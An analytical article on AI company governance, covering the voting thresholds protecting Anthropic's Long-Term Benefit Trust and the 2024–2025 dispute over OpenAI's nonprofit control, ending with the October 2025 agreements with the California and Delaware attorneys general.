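The certificate also requires at least 75% of the board, or four directors out of five, to approve any amendment to the Class T provisions. When the Trust elects one director, the other four can give board approval without that director. When it elects two, at least one of them must agree, and when it elects three, at least two must. The board had four directors in June 2024. If the rule counts only directors in office, the protection was weaker then, because the three directors the Trust had not elected made up exactly 75% of the board.

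Other clauses protect Class T directly. It can become ordinary common stock only if the Trust consents, and while it exists Anthropic apparently cannot take away its holder's powers. Stein-Perlman first thought the company could get around this by amending the article on the board's composition, but then concluded that the protection covered that article too. If so, the certificate guards against what happened at Larkmoor, where the founders defeated the trust by enlarging the board and filling the new seats.

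From July 2024 Anthropic also had to give the Trust five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the total votes. Trustees who elected three directors could use those five days to replace them and block a sale that needed the board's approval, but trustees who elected only two could do no more than protest. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a trigger of 2%, because control of the votes could change hands through several smaller transfers.

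Stein-Perlman could not resolve one puzzle. If Anthropic can't weaken Class T while it exists, and Class T exists until the Trust agrees to convert it, the amendment threshold seems to have little effect, because the certificate would protect the Trust even against the supermajority. He said this reading "seems crazy" and suspected he had misunderstood the clause. He had no training in corporate law and warned that he would probably miss a well-hidden loophole.

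### Which holders could reach the threshold

Anthropic did not publish how many votes each holder had. Public reports name Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors who provided the $124 million raised in 2021, and Google and Salesforce among those in the $450 million round of May 2023. But some Series C shares have votes and others don't, and Stein-Perlman found no way to tell which investors held which kind.

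The stakes in this example are therefore assumed. Suppose there are 100 general votes:

| Holders | Assumed votes | Needed by group before November 2025 | Needed by group from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, 7 votes each | 49 | Four founders | Six founders |
| Series A investors | 20 | More than 10 votes | 10 votes |
| Other voting preferred investors | 20 | More than 10 votes | 15 votes |
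| Other holders of voting common stock | 11 | None | None |

Suppose also that one Series A investor has 12 votes and one later investor has 11. Before November 2025, those two investors and four founders could have reached the threshold and passed the change, even if the other three founders and everyone else had voted against it. Together the six have 51 votes, while the overall route requires 75.

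From November 2025 the same six holders no longer have enough votes. They need two more founders, plus another 4 votes from the later investors, which brings the total to 69. Any two founders who refuse can block this route.

Investors could not have done it without the founders in either period. In this example, everyone other than the founders has 51 votes, well below the 75 needed under the earlier rule or the 85 needed under the later one. Selling more voting stock could change that. If Anthropic issued 96 new votes to outsiders, the founders' 49 would fall to a quarter of the total, and the other holders could override them under the earlier rule if they all agreed. Under the later rule, that would take about 227 new votes.

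On these numbers, the founders' consent matters most. The certificate protected the Trust fairly well from outside investors but much less well from founders allied with friendly investors. That is a concern if the trustees ever need to restrain the founders, who also run the company. Class F stock is due to give the founders 50.1% of the general vote when Anthropic completes its stock market listing.

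### How far this answered the critics

The percentages in the certificate were better for the Trust than Stein-Perlman had feared. In a later comment he tentatively called the threshold "super reasonable". He also reported that, according to an independent person, the enforcement clause is a normal feature of Delaware law and matters only if the Trust breaks its rules. That is plausible for a purpose trust, but Stein-Perlman had not verified it.

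The reader who defined "powerless" in terms of a simple majority of investors was also mostly right, though by less than the 5% estimate suggests. Simple majorities were enough until November 2025, but one had to come from the founders.

The larger gap is in the Trust Agreement. Stockholders can't use a failsafe by themselves if it works only through the certificate, because the board must also approve any change to the certificate. The Trust Agreement could provide such a failsafe, for example by letting a supermajority of stockholders dismiss the trustees and appoint new ones. The certificate's protections wouldn't prevent this, because Class T would keep all its powers and the new trustees would use them to elect different directors.

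The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, using a later version of the certificate. That version gave other stockholders no way to override the Trust, so any such power had to be in the Trust Agreement. If Morley and colleagues are right that all the documents share one set of amendment processes, the Trust Agreement's thresholds are probably the same as the certificate's, but outsiders could not check this in 2024.

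A second private document, the Voting Agreement, defines who counts as a "Founder", so even the published threshold depends on an unpublished term. The Trust also appears to be a party to the agreement, which could oblige the trustees to vote for certain candidates, though nothing published suggests that it does.

Israel gave TIME another reason why the events at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Directors whom the Trust elects still owe duties to stockholders, and TIME concluded that they could probably not act as drastically as OpenAI's board had. That conclusion seems legally overstated. Delaware's lenient test for a PBC's balancing decisions leaves directors ample room to delay a model or replace a chief executive, and stockholders who sued would find it hard to win.

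Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, told Stein-Perlman in 2024 that he expected the company to publish more about its governance. On 7 October 2026, loops still listed the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement as private.

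## The dispute over ending nonprofit control of OpenAI, 2024 to September 2025

In September 2024, less than a year after Altman's dismissal and return, Reuters reported that OpenAI would move control of its core business from the nonprofit to a for-profit public benefit corporation (PBC), according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) outlined a structure in which its existing for-profit company would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI’s operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire staff for charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

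### What the first plan would have changed

Before the December plan, the nonprofit's directors had ultimate control of the business, which they managed through OpenAI GP LLC. Under the plan, the officers would have answered to the PBC's board, and the board to the stockholders. The nonprofit would have been one of several stockholders, and OpenAI did not say how many votes the nonprofit's stake would carry. If the nonprofit had held, for example, 30% of a single class of ordinary shares, the other stockholders could have agreed on a list of candidates and elected the entire board.

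The Markup noted that OpenAI did not explicitly say the nonprofit would lose control. But the outline gave the nonprofit no means of exercising control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) later described the proposal as removing the nonprofit from oversight of the for-profit activities.

OpenAI wanted the change partly because it now needed so much money that investors expected conventional equity. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", though OpenAI had designed it roughly that way. Not for Private Gain cited Altman's 2023 Senate testimony that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. It added that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission.

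### Why Delaware and California had a say

The OpenAI nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. She disclosed the investigation to the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).

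California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act covers charities from other states that do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes, including the OpenAI nonprofit, which has its headquarters in San Francisco. The Act lets the attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigate whether a charity is following its founding documents, question people under oath and demand records. On 6 December 2024, three weeks before OpenAI published its outline, one of his deputies asked the company to explain by 8 January how it planned to restructure, what its assets were worth and how it would transfer them. Bonta's office later declined to tell The Markup whether it had received any answers.

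One possible objection to California's role is the internal affairs doctrine, under which courts leave a corporation's internal matters, such as its bylaws and board meetings, to the state where it incorporated. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) relies on an exception for cases where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. The exception seems to fit reasonably well, since the charity built up nearly all its assets in California. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point while they were cooperating with both attorneys general, so no court tested it.

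Either attorney general could have gone to court. Jennings could have argued that the transfer was ultra vires, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. *Not for Private Gain* reads *Oberly v. Kirby* as holding that a deal that clearly threatens a charity's purpose does not bind the charity, even if disinterested directors approved it. On that reading, a Delaware court could have blocked the transfer or treated it as void. Bonta could have asked a California court to halt the restructuring, order a full accounting of the charity's assets and move them to charities with different directors. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that the judge in Musk's case thought she could block the restructuring if Musk had the right to sue. The attorneys general's right to sue was not in doubt, but neither of them sued.

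### The petition and the first open letter

On 9 April 2025, about 60 nonprofits, labor groups and foundations, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned Bonta to take OpenAI to court. Such a petition obliges his office to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

The petitioners' best argument was that ending the charity's control would remove the justification for a transfer made in 2019, when OpenAI moved its staff, research and computing resources from the charity to the new for-profit company. They accepted that the transfer was lawful, but only because the charity's board controlled that company.

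They also argued that the board had already lost control in practice, since it could not make Altman's dismissal last. They therefore wanted Bonta to have the assets valued and distributed to charities fully independent of OpenAI, rather than left with that board. Their model was the approach California's regulators took in the 1990s, when they insisted on new, independent foundations as nonprofit health providers turned into businesses. Blue Cross of California gave more than $3 billion in stock to two such foundations.

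The petition asked for an injunction, but one of its leaders, Fred Blackwell, who ran the San Francisco Foundation, told Politico, "This isn’t about trying to stop the conversion" (quoted in the foundation's *News Round-Up*). He wanted to make sure that assets built up for the public stayed with the public.

The people behind Not for Private Gain did want to stop it. They wrote to both attorneys general on 17 April and delivered the letter to OpenAI's board the following Tuesday, NBC DFW reported. There were more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, according to Fortune. They asked the officials to keep the nonprofit in control and listed six safeguards at risk:

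- the rule that the mission comes before profit
- the directors' duty to the mission, which the attorneys general could enforce
- the caps on investors' profits
- the commitment to a majority-independent board
- the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI that OpenAI built
- the OpenAI Charter's promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival

They did not know the outcome for several of these because OpenAI had not said what it intended. They also thought halting the plan would not be enough, since the existing safeguards had not stopped managers from trying to remove them. They wanted the board to have its own staff and budget, receive regular information about possible conflicts with the mission, and exclude any director who had undermined the integrity of the restructuring decision.

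Competitors also wrote to the officials. Meta urged Bonta in December to stop the conversion. Musk's lawyer asked both attorneys general to let outside investors bid for the nonprofit's stake, the NZ Herald reported. In February, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Musk also asked California to join his lawsuit. Bonta's office refused in a letter dated 14 April, saying that Musk had not shown that this would benefit the public and that he appeared to want the charity's assets for his own purposes, Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

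### OpenAI's reversal in May

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The for-profit company would still become a PBC, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder, and OpenAI would drop the profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. He called the change "not a sale". OpenAI attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general.

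A smaller group of the signatories replied that month with a second Not for Private Gain letter. They called the announcement a possible step in the right direction, but argued that electing a company's directors gives much less power than managing it. The nonprofit managed the existing business under an agreement that put the mission above profit, whereas a controlling stockholder normally only elects and removes directors and votes on fundamental transactions. The PBC's directors would also have to balance the mission against investors' interests, whoever appointed them. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for favoring profit, their replacements would have the same legal duties and might make the same choice.

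That last point is somewhat overstated, because Delaware's test for a balancing decision is lenient. The signatories had a stronger argument that nothing would oblige the new directors to put the mission first. They knew of no reported case in which stockholders had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit, more than a decade after the state created the form. They mainly asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that made the mission the directors' primary duty. They also wanted either contractual powers for the nonprofit at least as broad as those it already had, or another enforcement system as strong as oversight by the attorneys general.

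On 15 May OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page response to the April petition, which Obsolete first reported. It described the nonprofit's powers more specifically than OpenAI had in public. The nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". Some major decisions, including a sale or a change of mission, would need its consent. The table compares the existing structure with the two plans.

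| Question | Structure in 2024 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the business? | OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit owns | The PBC's board | The PBC's board |
| Who appoints and removes those managers? | The nonprofit | Stockholders, presumably by ordinary vote | The nonprofit |
| Who must consent to a sale or a new mission? | The nonprofit | Not stated | The nonprofit |
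| What do the managers owe? | The mission first | A balance of mission, investors and others | The same balance, unless the certificate says otherwise |
| Who can enforce the mission? | The attorneys general, through the nonprofit | Large stockholders | Large stockholders, and the attorneys general as far as the nonprofit's own powers reach |

The May plan restored most of the power over appointments that the nonprofit would have lost, but not its direct management or the rule that profit comes second. The final terms of October 2025 addressed part of what was still missing.

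### The attorneys general's letter of September

Bonta and Jennings met with OpenAI and then wrote jointly to its board on 5 September 2025, after reports linking chatbots to recent deaths. "The recent deaths are unacceptable," they wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that their offices would enforce this. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) quotes them as telling the board that its recapitalization plan "is subject to review". They added that OpenAI had to have adequate measures to avoid harming people before it got to benefiting humanity.

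The for-profit company makes ChatGPT, while the two officials' special authority is over the charity. In this letter they treated ChatGPT's safety as part of the charity's legal duty. That position is easy to defend when the charity manages the company. It would have been much harder to defend under the December plan, because the nonprofit could not have ordered a change to ChatGPT, and a court could hardly have blamed it for failing to do so.

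The officials also had leverage without winning a lawsuit, because an investigation or a court case could delay the restructuring OpenAI needed. Later that month Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by steps the company had taken, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

### Whether control is a charitable asset

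The central question in the dispute was whether OpenAI's nonprofit could sell its control of the company at a fair price and spend the money on its charitable purpose, as a charity may do with a building.

Charity law makes ending nonprofit control harder than an ordinary sale, because a charity must use its assets for its own purpose and cannot switch to another good cause. The petitioners cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a 1977 case in which a California court ruled that a corporation that had long run a hospital could not use its assets to fund medical clinics. However desirable the clinics were, they did not fit the corporation's stated purpose. Grants for health care and education may be excellent, but OpenAI's purpose concerns AGI, and such grants have little to do with how anyone develops or releases it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without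 Justification* (2025) argued that a company may abandon nonprofit purposes only under specific conditions, which OpenAI probably did not meet.

*Not for Private Gain* went further and argued that no price would be enough for the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit could decide how one of the world's leading AI developers built and released its models, and nobody was offering comparable influence that it could buy with the proceeds of a sale. The letter compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

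Other critics proposed dollar figures. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen valued control at $30 billion or more in October 2024. The petitioners wanted any valuation to include the nonprofit's right to direct OpenAI and to total at least the $97.4 billion that Musk's group had bid. OpenAI's December plan gave no figure for control. The nonprofit would have exchanged its existing economic interest for shares of equivalent value, so it might have received nothing for giving up control.

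These positions lead to different remedies. A large enough payment to an independent foundation would have met Blackwell's concern but not the open letter's main objection. In an auction, for example, Musk might have outbid everyone else, which would have made the nonprofit very rich but given the owner of a rival AI company control of OpenAI.

OpenAI had a serious answer, spread over several documents. Its mission concerns what happens to the world when someone builds AGI, and it can affect that only if it is among the leading developers, as the OpenAI Charter had said in 2018. By its own count OpenAI had raised about $137 million in cash donations, whereas Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion. If the nonprofit kept all its powers but OpenAI could no longer raise money, the nonprofit would have complete authority over a company that no longer mattered,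 and businesses with no charitable duty would build AGI. On this view, the value of control depends on the company's position, so directors who gave up some control to protect that position could be serving the nonprofit's purpose faithfully.

After May, OpenAI's lawyers had a stronger answer. They wrote that the nonprofit was not giving up control, so there was no change of control to put a value on and no need for an injunction. They described the nonprofit's charitable assets as "principally" its equity in the for-profit company, and denied that any of those assets had been diverted to private use. They also pointed out that the Mozilla Foundation has long pursued its mission through a for-profit subsidiary.

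The signatories had already responded to the argument about competition. That argument assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI before its rivals, and they saw little in OpenAI's record to support this. They cited reports of rushed safety testing and a broken promise to give a fifth of OpenAI's computing power to a safety team. They thought OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly because of the nonprofit's duty to the public, which the plan would have removed. They also noted that OpenAI's complaints about fundraising were mostly about the unfamiliar profit caps, and that it had never explained why simplifying the shares required removing the nonprofit.

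OpenAI's reversal is the best evidence for that last objection. In May 2025 it dropped the profit caps, kept the nonprofit in control and still expected to raise the money. Either ending nonprofit control had never been necessary for that, or investors expected the reduced form of control not to trouble them much.

The claim that money could never replace control is weaker than the claim that control belongs to the charity, because the first is a prediction about influence that reasonable people could dispute. Obsolete, which was critical of the restructuring, suggested that a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion, lobbying for binding safeguards on all developers, might do more for the mission than one that supervised a single company. The board's failure to use its legal power successfully in November 2023 is also a reason not to value that power too highly. But OpenAI's December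 plan offered neither an independent nonprofit of that kind nor a payment for control.

### What the letters established

OpenAI's lawyers admitted in a letter to Bonta that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds, and that the money the company did raise depended on near-term changes to its structure. So the nonprofit's directors were deciding the charity's future under a financial deadline they had accepted. Obsolete reported that investors had declined because of nonprofit governance, but the lawyers blamed the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", wording that fits the profit caps at least as well as nonprofit governance.

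The letter is weaker as a rebuttal of the petition. OpenAI's lawyers called it "just not true" that the company planned to eliminate the nonprofit's control. This was accurate on 15 May, but the petitioners had written on 9 April, when the December plan was still in force, and the lawyers acknowledged that the board had decided only in May to keep the nonprofit in control. Their account of the nonprofit's future powers was a statement of intent, and they noted that details remained to be settled. They based their claim that the 2019 transfer was at fair value on a valuation they did not attach.

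In a court filing on 9 April, OpenAI (2025) said that it had had "one mission" since its founding. In its December outline, it had acknowledged that it "rephrased" the mission in 2019, but maintained that the goal was the same. The petitioners considered the loss of the original commitment to open source a real change and suspected, mainly because of the timing, that Microsoft's investment was the reason.

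The petition wrongly states that the board learned from Twitter about the full release of GPT-2, an early language model. The headline of the article it cites is about the launch of ChatGPT. The petition's claim that employees supported Altman in 2023 to protect their own financial stakes is an inference. OpenAI's lawyers rejected it, but they did not offer evidence about the employees' motives either.

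The letters also don't show exactly why OpenAI changed its mind in May. Jennings's office says the company did so after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta, and OpenAI also credits its talks with them. Neither side has made public what the two officials said in those talks or whether they threatened to sue.

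## Who appoints OpenAI's board under the October 2025 agreements

OpenAI and the attorneys general of California and Delaware settled the terms of nonprofit control at the end of October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU, is dated 27 October. Delaware approved OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation the next day, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Delaware Attorney General Jennings also announced her Statement of No Objection that day.

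The certificate gives the nonprofit its powers over OpenAI Group. The MOU and the Statement list the conditions on which Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose the recapitalization. The two lists are nearly identical, but California's adds terms about OpenAI's headquarters and its charitable assets in the state. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) matches the two lists paragraph by paragraph.

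Under these documents, the nonprofit's board appoints every director of OpenAI Group, and no other stockholder can appoint one. The MOU doesn't change how the nonprofit fills its own board, so its directors presumably still elect one another, as they did under the 2016 bylaws. The chain of control therefore runs from the officers to OpenAI Group's board and ends at the nonprofit's board.

### Appointment is exclusive, but removal is not

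The nonprofit holds its powers through Class N common stock, which no one else owns. Paragraph 2 of the MOU refers to the nonprofit board's "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but only to its "power and authority" to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice makes the same distinction in its summary of the Statement.

The nonprofit can remove directors, but under Article V of OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, stockholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain. Delaware's default rule would have let only Class N stockholders remove these directors without cause. Stockholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. A summary on Mondaq overlooks the stockholders' removal power when it credits the nonprofit with "exclusive authority to appoint and remove"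 directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* and Obsolete made the same mistake, although Obsolete had obtained and published the certificate.

The other stockholders would find it hard to remove directors without the nonprofit, because removal takes two-thirds of the votes. Suppose votes follow the stakes at closing, when the nonprofit had 26% and everyone else 74%, and the threshold is two-thirds of all shares, including those not voted. Holders of about 90% of the remaining stock would then have to agree, so Microsoft, with roughly 27% of the company, could stop a removal by abstaining. The nonprofit can't block a removal by itself, since that takes more than a third of the votes, and its position weakens as OpenAI Group issues new shares. If its stake fell to 15%, the others would need only about 78% of the remaining stock.

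Even a successful vote would not give investors a director of their own. OpenAI Group had eight directors when the recapitalization closed, so the other stockholders could have removed two in a year. The nonprofit would then choose the replacements, since the default rule, under which the remaining directors fill vacancies, would conflict with its "sole" power to appoint. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors could remove directors they consider too focused on the mission. They could, but the nonprofit could appoint equally focused replacements the next day, so the power is more useful as a warning than as a way to take over the board.

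OpenAI Group's own board, not the nonprofit, appoints the company's chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reported an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk. According to Schizer, bylaws from October 2025 let the board dismiss the chief executive only if two-thirds of the directors who aren't employees agree. Before that, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. If he is right, three of the seven nonemployee directors at closing could have kept Altman in office until the nonprofit replaced them.

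### Why a 26% stake appoints the whole board

OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the nonprofit held 26% of the company at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the other 47%. Microsoft appoints no directors, even though its stake was slightly larger than the nonprofit's.

The nonprofit's right to appoint directors of OpenAI Group comes from its Class N stock, so it would appoint the same number with a 5% equity stake as with its current 26%. The 26% is conventional equity, which determines the nonprofit's share of any gains. An article in Fortune (2026) stated that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control" in the restructuring. That would be right if OpenAI Group had a single class of stock and its holders elected the board by ordinary vote, as they presumably would have under the December 2024 plan.

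The stake's value has changed considerably without affecting appointments. Not For Private Gain (2026) put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. Three months later, Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cited a lower figure from The New York Times.

The size of the stake does affect a vote to remove directors, and it may affect the judgment of the nonprofit's own board. The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI describes the warrant as a way to link the nonprofit's resources to the company's long-term value. Not For Private Gain describes it as a reason for the nonprofit to favor speed where caution might serve the public better, including in decisions about releasing models. Both descriptions are accurate, and the incentive to favor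 speed is a real drawback of compensating a supervisor with stock in the company it supervises.

Microsoft's influence comes mainly from contracts, and none of the reported terms gives it a seat on the board. Obsolete reported that Microsoft could have blocked the recapitalization but agreed to it in return for its stake and new partnership terms. Under those terms, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). Not For Private Gain notes that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI, as they previously did. OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. Microsoft gave up its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware and its exclusivity as a cloud provider.

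In February 2025, before the decision to keep the nonprofit in control, OpenAI was considering giving it special votes as a defense against Musk's takeover bid, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (2025). That origin doesn't weaken the right, but it shows that the right can also benefit directors. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company, Class N stock would chiefly strengthen those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft.

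### Six decisions that need the nonprofit's approval

Under paragraph 7 of the MOU, OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's prior written approval to do any of the following:

1. amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines
2. amend Article III of its certificate, which states the mission
3. agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event" (typically a merger or sale of the company) or a sale of material assets
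4. issue more Class N stock
5. issue or create stock that votes on the election of directors, with exceptions for Class B common stock
6. amend its certificate or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock in that capacity

The second approval right fills a gap in Delaware law, which by default gives a class of stock that elects directors no clear veto over deleting the company's public benefit. Article III also requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. OpenAI Group can't drop that rule without the nonprofit's agreement either.

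The last three approval rights protect the appointment right. At Larkmoor, the founders defeated the trust by adding board seats and filling them. OpenAI Group's other stockholders couldn't do this, because the nonprofit would fill any new seat, and they would need its approval to create another class of stock that can vote on directors.

The exception for Class B stock is puzzling, because Class B should not need one if only Class N votes on appointments. The drafters may have treated the vote to remove directors as part of the "election" of directors. In that case, OpenAI Group could issue Class B shares in an acquisition without asking the nonprofit, and each new share would slightly reduce the nonprofit's weight in a removal vote. Paragraph 7 leaves further detail to "definitive documents", so the answer depends on the certificate and those documents rather than on the MOU's summary.

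Many important decisions are not on the list, so OpenAI Group can choose a chief executive, set a budget, sign a computing contract, lobby a legislature or sell ordinary nonvoting shares without the nonprofit's written approval. Under a separate arrangement, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt model releases. On everything else, the nonprofit's main recourse is to replace directors whose choices it dislikes.

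### How the nonprofit could give up control

The nonprofit's control lasts only as long as it keeps its Class N stock. Paragraphs 2 and 7 of the MOU both open with that condition, and paragraph 2 leaves the decision to relinquish the stock, "if ever", to the nonprofit's board. The directors who hold the appointment right can therefore end it, along with the six approval rights, by giving up the stock. The MOU sets no minimum holding period, does not specify who may receive the stock and does not require a supermajority vote to relinquish it.

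Charity law still applies to such a vote. Paragraph 5 requires the nonprofit's directors to further the mission, so they would need to explain how giving up control did that, and either attorney general could challenge them in court. A challenge would reopen the dispute over the December 2024 plan, and OpenAI would be in a somewhat weaker position because it has since promised nonprofit control in writing.

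Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate
- an amendment that would remove the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduce the other rights of Class N stock
- a move of either organization's headquarters out of California

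The Statement contains the same duty toward Delaware, except for the headquarters. The MOU defines neither "change of control" nor "consenting". Surrendering the Class N stock would probably count as consenting to a change of control, but paragraph 19 surprisingly doesn't list it by name, even though paragraph 2 expressly allows the surrender.

The attorney general can use the 21 days' notice to study the proposal, object and try to persuade the nonprofit, but has no veto. After that, the nonprofit may consent, and the attorney general would have to persuade a judge to stop it.

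The California Attorney General secured terms that make the three weeks' notice more useful. The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete one does not count as filed, so it does not start the three weeks. A notice that arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday counts from the next business day. The attorney general may hire experts to review the transaction, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs. No paragraph of the MOU grants the attorney general a power to approve or reject the transaction, although the clause on costs mentions "making the determination", which sounds like one.

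### What the attorneys general can enforce

The MOU is a contract between Bonta, on behalf of the people of California, and the nonprofit. OpenAI Group is not a separate party, though many of the promises concern its conduct. If OpenAI Group failed to publish an annual report on its mission, for example, the attorney general would probably have to sue the nonprofit, which could then use its power over OpenAI Group's board to press the company. Renny Hwang signed for the nonprofit. He is deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a company in the for-profit part of the group.

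Paragraph 28 of the agreement states that the attorney general relied "expressly and solely" on OpenAI's information and representations. Under paragraph 22, his decision not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material fact, its business has not changed in a way that would make the information out of date, and the nonprofit's board approved the deal. OpenAI reports that the board approved it unanimously.

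If the information OpenAI gave the state was false, Bonta or a successor could argue that the state's consent no longer stands. That threat would have been strong before the recapitalization closed, but it is weaker now because a court would hesitate to undo a transaction that many investors and employees have relied on.

Disputes under the MOU go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides accepted its jurisdiction in advance. They can end the agreement only jointly and in writing, and the MOU does not require them to tell the public first. It sets no fines or other automatic penalties. Under paragraph 25, oral understandings don't count, so anything else that Altman or his colleagues promised Bonta in conversation has no force under the agreement.

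Paragraph 18 requires members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers of OpenAI Group every quarter. OpenAI must help set an agenda and supply timely information. Not For Private Gain reported that nothing about the number or content of these meetings was public by September 2026, but presumed that OpenAI was complying. It also found that the nonprofit still held its Class N stock and that OpenAI Group had not amended its certificate.

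The attorneys general also keep their ordinary authority over charities. The nonprofit's directors must follow their duty to the mission when they appoint and remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could therefore, in principle, intervene if the nonprofit appointed directors who undermined the mission or failed to remove them. Such a case would be hard to win unless the choice was obviously bad, because a judge would have to second-guess the nonprofit's view of who would make a good director.

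The two officials have authority over less of the business than under the old structure, because the nonprofit no longer manages it. But they can now enforce specific written promises and ask about them at scheduled meetings, whereas their earlier oversight depended on someone deciding to open an investigation. Not For Private Gain says this could mean more oversight in practice. Jennings, at least, suggested she was willing to sue, telling the Financial Times that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

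### The same people on both boards

When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit had nine directors, eight of whom made up OpenAI Group's entire board. The ninth, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings without a vote. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards, as Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). Kolter remained the only nonprofit director without a seat on OpenAI Group's board.

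The overlap makes the nonprofit's power to dismiss directors much less useful, because eight of the nine people who could use it would be judging their own work. Obsolete quotes Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the Not For Private Gain letters, raising the same concern.

At closing, the nonprofit's board could not overrule a majority of OpenAI Group's board if every director attended and voted the same way on both. Five votes were a majority of OpenAI Group's eight directors and also of the nonprofit's nine, so Kolter, the only nonprofit-only director, could not reverse a decision by joining the three who had lost the vote. If one of the eight left OpenAI Group's board but stayed on the nonprofit's, the company's board would have seven members and could decide by four votes to three. The three who lost could then join the two nonprofit-only directors and win by five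 to four. The nonprofit still could not reverse a decision that passed by five votes to two.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen went further and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory" because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". His objection is to the nonprofit's record, so it would apply even if the two boards shared no members. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that the combined enterprise was already functioning as a for-profit corporation by November 2023 at the latest.

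Weissman's claim overstates the record, because the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023. The dismissal was reversed within days, which Verfassungsblog (2026) attributes to pressure from Microsoft, and most of the directors behind it then left the board. But another attempt to use the same right could succeed with better preparation or more support from employees.

The MOU also requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it lets that board decide who qualifies. Altman does not qualify because he is an employee. Obsolete noted that three others, Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or stood to gain from its work. If those three did not qualify either, only four of the eight directors at closing would have been independent, one short of a majority. Not For Private Gain raised a similar concern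 about Vélez and Vince, whose companies are significant customers.

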